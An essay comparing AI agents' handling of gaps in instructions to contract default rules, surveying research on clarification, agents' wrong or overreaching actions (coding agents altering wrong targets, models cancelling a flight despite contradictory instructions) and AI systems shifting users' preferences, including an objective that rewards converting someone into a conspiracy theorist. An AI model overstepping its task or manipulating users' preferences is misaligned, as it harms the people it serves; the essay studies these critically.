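A person who gives an AI system a task leaves most of it unsaid, much as the parties to a contract do. In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Economists had already explained that contracts have gaps because nobody foresees every event, some terms cost too much to write, and courts cannot check others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that engineers face similar limits when they write an AI system's objective. They borrowed the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the objective doesn't mention vases, the robot will knock it over. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases would walk around it, because law and ordinary norms supply the missing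 term.

In that example, the gap is in an objective written by engineers. AI agents, which are language models that can search the web, edit files or make purchases, now take instructions directly from users and find gaps as they work. They have learned many ordinary norms from text, and most would probably avoid breaking the vase. General norms help less when the instructions leave out what a particular user wanted.

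### Four responses to a missing term

Suppose the shop from the parcel example tells an AI agent to book next-morning delivery. The carrier's website offers full cover against late delivery for $8 extra, and the shop has said nothing about cover. The agent can choose an option and carry on without comment, or choose one and say what it assumed. It can also ask the shop, or stop without booking.

An AI agent that chooses an option its instructions leave open is filling a gap, as a court does with a contract. If it chooses what most customers want, it applies a majoritarian default. If it bases the choice on the shop's past bookings, the choice resembles a tailored default. Asking the shop resembles the law's refusal to supply a term, since the shop then has to decide. Stopping without asking is harsher, because the shop loses its delivery and may not find out why. Stating an assumption works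 like publishing a default, provided the shop reads it before the parcel leaves.

An inferred default is the choice an AI system makes for a user on a point the user left open. Judges set the legal default in *Hadley* publicly, so a shop that dislikes it can look it up and write a different clause. An AI agent chooses an inferred default itself when it applies it, often without telling the user, and a user who doesn't know about a default can't opt out of it, however easy opting out is.

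The shop and its agent don't bargain over the point either. A hypothetical bargain is what two parties with opposed interests would have agreed to, whereas here the agent has to work out what the shop would have said if it had thought about cover. That should be easier, since only the shop's wishes matter. But bargaining can also alert a party to something it hadn't considered. A carrier that wants to limit its liability has a reason to raise the subject, and the shop then learns that there is something to decide. Without that bargaining, the subject may not come up at all unless the agent raises it.

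### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions leave gaps, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A new subsection covers how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This comes close to instructing the model to use tailored defaults.

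The Spec describes an aim, and OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That is a weakness in handling unstated wishes, because the difficult cases are the ones where two readings of a request are both reasonable.

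Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models and is used in training them. It asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to goals and standards that the user has not stated. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, it suggests finding a way to ask a person while continuing to work, or making choices clear and reversible. The problem described above is much less serious when the user can see and undo an inferred default, because the default is then about as easy to replace as a legal one with a simple opt-out.

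### How often research agents notice a gap

Deep-research agents search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first studied what people leave out of their questions to these agents. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked an agent questions from their own work and rewrote those that produced disappointing reports. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The most common omission was a limit on scope, such as a place or a period (45 percent of the 176), followed by precise technical terms (37 percent) and preferences about the answer, such as which criteria to compare (33 percent).

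Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three standard test sets and gave the complete and stripped versions to three agents. Nothing in the agents' instructions suggested that a question might be incomplete. These were the responses to 499 questions from one test set, ResearchQA, after the researchers had removed all three kinds of information:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
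|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The figures depend a good deal on the questions. In another test set, DR Tulu stated an assumption about half the time. But agents rarely asked for missing information in any test set. When only the scope or only the user's preferences were missing, no agent asked in more than 2.1 percent of runs.

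The reports on stripped questions met much less of the original need. On a scale from 0 to 1, DR Tulu's average score on ResearchQA fell from 0.79 to 0.29, and Tongyi DeepResearch's fell from 0.84 to 0.33. The citations that the researchers could check supported the text about as well as before, so checking them would not have alerted a reader to the problem. In one example, a question about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery lost its reference to the surgery. The resulting report dealt largely with coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score halved.

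Some of this criticism is unfair, because a question with no place, period or technical term may simply be broad, and a broad answer to it is not a mistake. Removing preferences alone usually lowered scores only a little, often by an amount that chance could explain. But the searches suggest where the agents' defaults came from. When scope was missing, fewer of the search terms came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything the agent had read so far. Wen and colleagues attribute those terms to what the model learned in training. The agents seem to have used something like a majoritarian default, but based on what was most common in the training data rather than on what most people who ask such questions want.

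In three of the four conditions, agents that stated their assumption lost more quality than agents that noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice mainly big gaps. If so, the comparison is not evidence against stating assumptions. It does suggest that a stated assumption is a weak safeguard in this setting, because the user reads it in a finished report and has to rerun the whole search to replace it.

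### Coding agents and vague instructions

A wrong guess does more damage when the agent can delete things. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identified its target (four levels) and how far the damage from a mistake would spread (two levels). Five combinations of model and agent software each attempted all 2,208 prompts, without needing permission to act.

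The agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less certain, but the rate did not rise steadily as the intended action became vaguer. Across four levels, from the clearest action to the vaguest, Anthropic's Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, asked in 30, 34, 63 and 50 percent of runs. The first figure is high because it includes many prompts with a clear action but an unclear target. Ji and colleagues explain the drop at the vaguest level by pointing out that when the target is unclear, it is obvious what to ask. An agent that sees three old branches can ask which one the user means. When the purpose is vague, the agent has nothing so definite to ask about, so it guesses or stops.

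The largest gaps in instructions may therefore prompt fewer questions from an agent than moderate ones. Similarly, the parties to a contract do not negotiate over an event that neither has imagined.

How often an agent asks the user a question also depends on the product. Across all the prompts, DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent of runs and Haiku in Claude Code asked in 44.5 percent. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex software but in 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask.

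When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56 to 68 percent of runs. They often did not act, so this was 27 to 46 percent of all runs. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because most of the prompts were deliberately vague and several of the models were small and have been overtaken by newer releases. The effect of naming the target precisely is more informative. When the instruction named it exactly, 68 percent of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 9 percent when the reference was vaguest.

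An agent could score well on such tests by asking about everything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with 263 pairs of tasks, in which the agent should act in one version but refuse or ask in the other because of a single change. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always asking earns nothing. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5 percent of pairs. The best score was 69 percent on pairs with a missing detail and 53 percent on pairs with an ambiguous instruction, though each of these groups contained only about 30 to 40 pairs. Models that were good at completing tasks were not noticeably better at knowing when to hold back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

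### What agents gain by asking

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking questions helps agents on long tasks. They created 285 incomplete tasks by removing one or two details from tasks that models could already do, or mostly do. Agents attempted these with and without a tool to question a simulated user, a language model given the missing details. The table shows the share of tasks on which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts, for jobs that require several software tools and for programming repairs.

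| Tasks | Model | Could not ask | Could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Software tools | GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Software tools | Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| Programming | GPT-5.2 | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Programming | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Programming | Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 72% | 0% |

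Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the software-tool tasks in their complete form but only 47 percent of the incomplete versions. Pu and colleagues had chosen half of the incomplete versions because agents always failed them, so this drop is weak evidence about ordinary gaps. The gain from asking questions is better evidence. It was large for models that used the tool for asking and absent for those that hardly used it.

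Asking more questions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, but with diminishing returns. Pu and colleagues told the model either that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, or that the user was waiting to answer. Across 300 attempts, it asked the busy user 124 questions and the waiting user 266. With no such message, it asked 186. Its average score, which gave credit for partly finished tasks, rose by 16.7 points with the busy user, 23.3 with no message and 25.6 with the waiting user. Going from 186 questions to 266 therefore added only 2.3 points.

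Better questions can do more than extra ones. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles requests from customers of a shop or an airline. They rewarded each question by

(1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)],

where P is the probability the model gives to the customer's true goal and L is the length of the text that states the goal. A question earns a reward if the answer makes the true goal look more likely than before, and earns nothing if the answer leaves the model where it was. Without any questions, the agent completed 15.4 percent of tasks. With an untrained questioner, which stepped in 4.2 times per task, it completed 14.9 percent. The trained one stepped in 1.3 times and raised the figure to 17.8 percent.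 These are small gains on a low base, but they came with far fewer interruptions.

The formula requires a goal that exists before anyone asks about it, and Pu and colleagues' simulated user likewise has the complete instruction. Both experiments assume what Korobkin called preference exogeneity. They measure how well an agent recovers a preference that someone has already written down, which is the easier part of the problem if some users haven't formed one.

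### When a question is worth its cost

A benchmark called Build What I Mean puts a price on asking. An agent reads an instruction for building a structure out of coloured blocks, and many instructions leave out a colour or a number. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and a question costs 5. Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026), in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, worked out when their agent should ask. If it guesses and is right with probability p, it can expect

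10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points.

If a question always leads to a correct structure, asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. Asking is better when 20p − 10 is less than 5, that is, when p is below 0.75.

When the number of blocks was missing, the agent could guess by copying the height of a neighbouring stack or assuming three, and these guesses were right about 65 percent of the time. Such a guess is worth 3 points on average, less than asking, so the agent should ask. Always assuming three, the most common number and therefore the majoritarian default, would be right in 53 percent of cases and worth only 0.6 points. When Whitten and colleagues stopped the agent from asking, the share of correct structures fell from 94.6 to 76.7 percent.

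Asking is worth less if the answers are unreliable. Another language model answered the agent's questions, and it could see the finished structure but not the instruction. When the agent asked how many blocks should be in "the stack", the answer was wrong 23 percent of the time because the other model couldn't tell which stack the agent meant. If the agent builds correctly with probability q after asking, the question is worth 20q − 15 points, and asking is better than guessing only when p is below q − 0.25. With q at 0.77, that threshold drops to 0.52, and the vague question is worth 0.4 points, compared with 3 for guessing. Whitten and colleagues dealt with this by having the agent name the colour of the blocks in the stack, so that the other model could find it.

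The same reasoning works for other stakes. If the right choice is better than the wrong one by an amount d, and a question costs c, the agent should ask when

p < q − c/d.

In the block game, d is 20 and c is 5. If a mistake lost 990 points instead of 10, d would be 1,000, and an agent that could rely on the answers should ask unless it was at least 99.5 percent sure. An agent that weighed possible losses this way would hold back much more often when a mistake could spread. But the coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as often when the possible damage was not contained (64.0 percent of runs) as when it was (65.5 percent). Liu and colleagues similarly found that models held back no more reliably on tasks that change something than on tasks that only produce a report.

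Under the formula, an agent should generally guess when the stakes are small. Suppose the wrong choice about cover would leave the shop $2 worse off on a parcel, and answering a question takes $1 of somebody's time. The agent should ask only if its chance of guessing right is below one half. With two options, tossing a coin gives it a one-half chance, so it should never ask about a single parcel. But the shop may send hundreds of parcels, and one answer could settle the choice for all of them, so the agent would do better to ask for a general rule.

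### Whether users can state the rule they want

People's answers may be least reliable when they state general rules. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when people want an AI system to offer help with an email. They wrote 16 scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort of composing a reply, the importance of the sender, and whether the email was routine or of a new kind. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and, for each pair, picked the scenario in which they would rather have help. Afterwards, they ranked the four factors by importance.

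Across the 16 scenarios, how strongly people wanted help had a correlation of 0.60 with effort and about zero with urgency, even though people ranked urgency first. Lai and colleagues then predicted each of the 750 choices using fixed weights on the four factors. Predictions with weights based on what people said were right 57.7 percent of the time, slightly worse than predictions that counted all four factors equally (58.9 percent). Predictions with weights based on how people had chosen were right 61.3 percent of the time.

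Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. The difference between 57.7 and 61.3 percent is only 27 choices out of 750, and the weights that predicted better probably had an advantage if they were derived from those same choices. The scenarios were also imaginary, and nobody received any help. Still, people gave a high rank to a factor that had no visible influence on their choices, which is a good reason not to base a standing default on a settings page alone.

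The study is a weaker argument against asking about a particular choice. Each comparison was itself a question, and the participants had no trouble answering it. They went wrong when they had to explain what their answers had in common. Similarly, the shop might be able to say whether it wants cover on a box of urgently needed machine parts, but not give a reliable rule for when cover is worth $8. An agent could ask about a few real parcels and work out the rule from the answers.

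Even a question about one parcel implies a starting point. "Shall I add full cover for $8?" makes limited cover the starting point, while "Shall I drop full cover and save $8?" makes it full cover. The starting point they were given swayed both Korobkin's students and the banks' overdraft customers. An agent can reduce the problem by listing both options with their prices and marking neither as the current one, as an active-choice form does.

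Lai and colleagues recommend learning from users' behaviour, so that users don't have to explain themselves. But the shop's past bookings are good evidence of what it wants only if the shop made those choices. If the agent chose limited cover the first time and the shop never noticed, the agent's guess will appear in the record as the shop's preference.

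## How an AI assistant's guesses can change the preferences it learns from

An AI assistant that learns from the shop's past bookings can go wrong in two ways. It can mistake its own unnoticed guess for the shop's preference. Its guess can also change what the shop wants. If the assistant keeps supplying limited cover, the shop may come to want it, and the booking record will then match the shop's preference.

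### A first guess that comes true

Suppose an assistant books deliveries for many shops. Half want limited cover (A) and half want full cover (B). The assistant doesn't know which shops want which, so it gives them all A and lets them change it. The shops that want A keep it. Of the rest, 40 percent also keep it, because they don't notice or don't bother to change it. In total, 70 percent of shops keep A (50 + 20), and an assistant that counts an unchanged choice as approval will conclude that 70 percent want A. If it had given them all B, it would have concluded that 70 percent want B.

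So far this is the two-default model from the discussion of pension plans, and no shop has changed its mind. Now suppose that a quarter of the shops that kept A despite wanting B come to want A. That is 5 shops in every 100, so the share wanting A rises to 55 percent. In the next round, 45 shops want B, 18 of them keep A anyway, and a quarter of those 18 come to want A, which raises the share to 59.5 percent.

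| Round | Shops in 100 that want A at the start | Shops that keep A | Shops that come to want A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 5 |
| 2 | 55 | 73 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 59.5 | 75.7 | 4.05 |

In each round, a tenth of the shops that still want B switch to wanting A, so after ten rounds about 83 in 100 want A. If the assistant had guessed B first, the same share would have ended up wanting B. Either guess becomes more accurate the longer the assistant sticks to it, and a developer who then surveyed the shops would find that it was right about most of them.

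The conversion rate of a quarter is invented, but people do go along with an AI system's suggestions in ways that make the system look better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators labelled 200 quotations, a task with no clear right answers. Some first saw labels suggested by a language model, and a control group saw none. The researchers scored the models on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding the right labels and avoiding wrong ones. Llama, an open model made by Meta, scored 0.79 when the "right" labels came from people who had seen its suggestions, about 0.35 higher than when they came from the control group. The scores can't show whether the annotators were persuaded or just went along, and some suggestions may have improved their labels. Without the control group, Llama would have seemed much closer to unaided human judgement than it was.

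People also tend to leave AI drafts unchanged when they have been told to correct them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points, then as a full paragraph. An AI model received one of the three and wrote its own paragraph, which the participants had to edit until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23 percent of the time, and most changes were small. The rate stayed below 30 percent whichever of the three the model received, even when it had only the rating and had to make up the reasons. The draft acted as a default because it stood unless the participant changed it. Some drafts were no doubt accurate, but the lack of edits is weak evidence that they were.

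### Scoring an assistant when preferences can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general model of AI systems that can affect what people want. They began with the Markov decision process, the usual model of a system that acts in steps. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state with some probability, and earns a reward from a fixed formula. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward formula. The model then specifies the probability

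T(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action),

so an action can change the person as well as the world.

This leaves open which θ should be used to judge the assistant's actions. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach. In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants the system never to do this, but as a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to do so. The shops are a milder case. A shop that could come to want either kind of cover has two possible sets of preferences, which favor different bookings.

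One answer is to score each action by what the person wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks do roughly this. Showing Bob his first conspiracy theory scores −100 because he dislikes it, but showing him each later one scores +100 because he has come to like them. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If doing nothing scores zero, a system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore scores highest by converting him, even if nobody designed it to manipulate anyone.

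An assistant that earns a point for every shop that keeps its choice has a similar incentive. If it supplies A three times, it earns 70 + 73 + 75.7 = 218.7 points per 100 shops. If it switches to B after the first round, it earns only 70 + 67 + 70.3 = 207.3, because it now has to win back some of the shops it just won over to A.

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, even though it means the system gains nothing by making people easier to please. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will draw him back if he starts to lose interest. Retraining on his current preferences may not help, because by then he will say he wants more. An assistant that treated the first round of bookings as the shops' initial preferences would also lock in a mistake,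 since 20 of the 70 shops that kept A never wanted it.

An assistant that serves people's initial preferences can also change them in ways they later dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he starts.

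Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring an AI system:

| Objective | What judges the system's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's preferences at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves the person satisfied |
| Initial reward | The person's preferences at the start | Locks preferences in, and can make the later person miserable |
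| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on those, and may still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
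| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could reach | May allow nothing except inaction |

Each objective studied either encouraged influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical. Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably fix this. It removes schemes that take many steps to work, but it can also hide the long-term harm of clickbait, which gains attention at first and loses trust later.

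The paper's examples are tiny and invented, so they can show that an objective can fail but not how often real systems do. The paper also assumes that the designers know every set of preferences and how each one changes. As the paper notes, this assumption strengthens the result, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge.

Carroll and colleagues' own criterion, ParetoUD, accepts a way of acting only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing under every reachable set of preferences. It then rules out any option if another is better under some of those preferences and no worse under the rest. When instructions leave a gap, the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means sending no parcel, limited and full cover are both better under either set of preferences, so both pass and the criterion doesn't settle which to use. If it means applying the carrier's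 usual limited cover, a shop that prefers limited cover would be worse off with full cover, so only limited cover passes. The criterion then keeps whatever default the carrier has set. A judge reconstructing a hypothetical bargain faces the same difficulty when the answer depends on which starting rule the judge imagines.

### Limiting how far an assistant can move people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They argue that people form preferences partly through interaction, so an AI system that people use regularly can't avoid influencing them. Designers should therefore limit the influence. In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within five constraints:

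- **Inner coherence:** the system should not set a person's immediate wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not look back at the end and wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should not move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the person's factual mistakes should not get worse.
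- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

Checking for reflective endorsement would reveal only part of the problem with the shops. Of every 100 shops, the 15 that kept A in the first round and still wanted B would object when asked, but the 5 that came to want A would approve.

Bounded influence fits those five better. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences at each time under the assistant with those under a baseline, and cap both the distance at any one time and the sum of the distances. If the shops choose for themselves in the baseline and nobody's wishes change, the assistant has moved the share wanting A by 5 points after one round and 9.5 after two. If the baseline is an assistant that always supplies B, the distances double to 10 and 19 points. Kanwal and Tran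 intend the cap at each time to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline, so a sudden jump that stops just short of the cap would pass.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge most of the difficulties. Somebody must choose the baseline, decide how to measure distance between preferences and set the caps, and each choice involves a value judgement. A baseline without intervention is also a poor guide where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. And an assistant can't observe preferences directly. It has to infer them from behaviour, and in the shops' case its own guesses have distorted the record of that behaviour. The proposal is a sketch for future work, and Kanwal and Tran have not tested it on people. They also suggest stricter safeguards for systems with more influence, which seems sensible, since an assistant that books one parcel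 has little chance to change anyone's preferences.

### Experiments on people who use AI

Several recent experiments measure whether using AI changes what people want or think, but most test the effects of exposure to AI or persuasion by it, not the effects of defaults.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of these answers, for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. Nobody could swap partners, so the assignment was closer to a mandatory rule than a default.

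The gap between the groups seems to come mostly from people who wanted AI less after talking to a person, rather than from people who wanted AI more after using it. Among the 529 people assigned to AI, about 68 percent had wanted it beforehand, and that share hardly changed. Among the 415 assigned to a person, the share wanting AI fell from about 62 percent to 45.5 percent. These comparisons are rough because the questions asked before and after differed slightly. But those who talked to a person came away thinking that human listeners were much less judgmental than they had expected, which may explain most of the gap.

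Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent (people could choose both). The share choosing AI rose most among people assigned to personal topics, from 31.6 to 43.2 percent, and fell from 20.2 to 19.0 percent among those assigned to impersonal topics. These two groups were far apart at the start despite random assignment, perhaps because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final sample. The researchers adjusted for the starting difference and still found an effect. But they measured only what people said they would do and didn't check whom those people later turned to.

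Repeated exposure can also make what people want differ from what they enjoy. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a language model's internal workings to make it more or less likely to befriend its users. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. By the end, people with a friendlier version scored 5.83 points higher on a 100-point scale of wanting to seek AI companionship in future than people with a colder one. The researchers found no clear effect a month later in a separate group that had only one conversation.

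Meanwhile, the friendlier versions became less enjoyable. Users at first rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to 4 points. For 23 percent of participants, attachment to the AI grew while their liking for it fell. An assistant that learned from continued use would mistake this attachment for growing approval, and one that learned from first impressions would overrate friendliness because it would miss the later decline. Four weeks of friendliness also had no measurable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

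The next two experiments test persuasion. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI tied its arguments to the person's job, income and values, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent when it did not. People noticed that the personalized AI had influenced them more, but their ratings of its correctness, trustworthiness and likeability were not detectably higher. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have missed the effect.

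*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how the position of an AI summary of customer reviews in an online shop affects opinions of a product. The study showed 278 people the summary before or after some of the reviews. On a five-point scale, the summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had about the same effect in either position. Participants often underestimated the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in about 16 percent of cases, although it had moved their opinions more in about 28 percent. The study tests persuasion and anchoring, the pull of whatever people see first. Participants made imaginary purchases for a friend, with no preselected option.

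Writing assistants are more like defaults because they supply words that the user can accept or replace. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about social media with suggestions from a model that either favoured or criticised it. Those with the favourable model were more likely to say in a later survey that social media was good for society. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two larger experiments with 2,582 people, in which autocomplete suggestions also moved opinions in a later survey towards the AI's position. An earlier version of the work, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of the influence. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had more effect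 than ready-written arguments for the same position.

The ready-written arguments did not work as well, which suggests that reading arguments was not enough to change people's minds. The researchers explain this by saying that people who accept a suggestion are in effect writing the opinion themselves, which can change what they believe. A shop that has shipped a hundred parcels with limited cover might similarly come to think of limited cover as its own policy. But a default takes effect when the user does nothing, whereas an autocomplete suggestion normally has to be accepted, so someone who never noticed the default has no action of their own to justify.

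Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. The writers read suggestions and decided whether to accept them instead of thinking up ideas. This resembles query theory, in which a default works by determining which reasons come to mind first. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. The study examines how the influence happens but provides little evidence of how large it is.

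### The experiment that is missing

A search of papers published since 2025 found no experiment that tests whether an AI assistant's inferred default changes what people would pay for a term (WTP) or accept to give it up (WTA). Korobkin's NextDay study therefore has no direct equivalent in which an AI system supplies the term.

Two papers come close to the missing experiment. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people who had talked to four AI assistants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, under rules that rewarded honest answers. These prices measure how much people value the assistant, not what they think of its choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports both willingness to accept and willingness to pay for ordinary goods, but the buyers and sellers were language models. With neutral wording, every model tested had a lower selling price than buying price, the reverse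 of the usual human pattern. Simulated users would therefore be a poor substitute for people in the missing experiment.

The experiment would not be hard to run. An assistant could book a series of deliveries for each participant, with limited cover as the default for a random half and full cover for the others, and let everyone change it. The researchers could then ask some people in each group for their buying or selling price, as Korobkin did, and ask the rest to choose between the two terms at various prices, with neither marked as current. The buying and selling prices would show whether people were attached to the default while they had it, and the neutral choices would show whether they still wanted that term more once it was no longer the starting point. If answers varied about as much as those of Korobkin's students, 60 people per group would give a good chance of detecting a difference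 of $1.25 a parcel, half the gap he found.

### What each remedy can detect

The simplest remedy is to show the user what the assistant assumed. This makes silence a little more informative, because a shop that read "limited cover chosen" and left it unchanged at least had the chance to object. But most of the writers who were shown the AI's paragraph and told to correct it left it as it was. Showing the assumption also does little to prevent a change in what people want. Digital Watch reports that warning people about the writing assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not stop their opinions from shifting. A visible default may even look like advice, so the assistant should say when it was only guessing.

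Another remedy is to discount silence and learn only from the choices users actively make, but this alone can introduce a different error. If the assistant gives every shop A and 30 in 100 change it to B, counting only those changes would suggest that every shop with an opinion wants B. The developer can correct for this by estimating what share of shops that dislike a default leave it in place. If that share is 40 percent, the 30 shops that changed are 60 percent of those that want B, so 50 want B. But the developer can't learn that share from a record in which every shop got A.

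Varying the default provides the missing figure. If a random half of the shops get A and the others get B, 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second will end up with A. As in the two-default model, the 40-point difference is the share of shops that keep a default they dislike.

Varying defaults does more harm when the assistant can already predict what most users want. When shops are evenly split, 20 in 100 end up with cover they don't want whether the assistant gives everyone A or assigns A and B at random. If 90 percent want A, giving everyone A leaves only 4 in 100 with the wrong cover, while an even random split leaves 20. An assistant with good grounds for its guess should therefore vary the default for only a small share of users, and not at all where a mistake would be expensive.

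Even with varied defaults, the record of what shops keep can't show whether any of them changed their minds. Suppose approval of the default climbs to 75.7 percent by the third round. That would happen if a quarter of the reluctant shops came round each time. It would also happen if no shop changed its mind but more of them got tired of correcting the assistant, so that 51 percent of those that disliked the default kept it. Asking with no default in place separates the two:

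| What the developer measures in the third round | Nothing has changed | Some shops have come to want the default | Some shops have stopped correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops that keep A when the assistant supplies it | 70% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| Shops that keep B when the assistant supplies it | 70% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| Shops that choose A with no default, after two rounds of A | 50% | 59.5% | 50% |
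| Shops that choose A with no default, after two rounds of B | 50% | 40.5% | 50% |

The last two rows are useful only because chance decided which shops got A. Without random assignment, a developer who found that 59.5 percent chose A could not tell whether those shops had wanted it from the start. Asking every shop for its preference before the first booking would also give a point of comparison. But Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research in which the way people are asked affects the preference they report, so asking early may itself create a preference the shop didn't have.

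Asking again later can detect changes that an immediate question misses. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the friendlier versions lost most of their lead in engagement within a month. But the assistant may have changed the person who gives the later answer. The 5 shops that came to want limited cover will confirm that preference each time, just as Bob will keep asking for conspiracy theories.

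### Changes that users welcome

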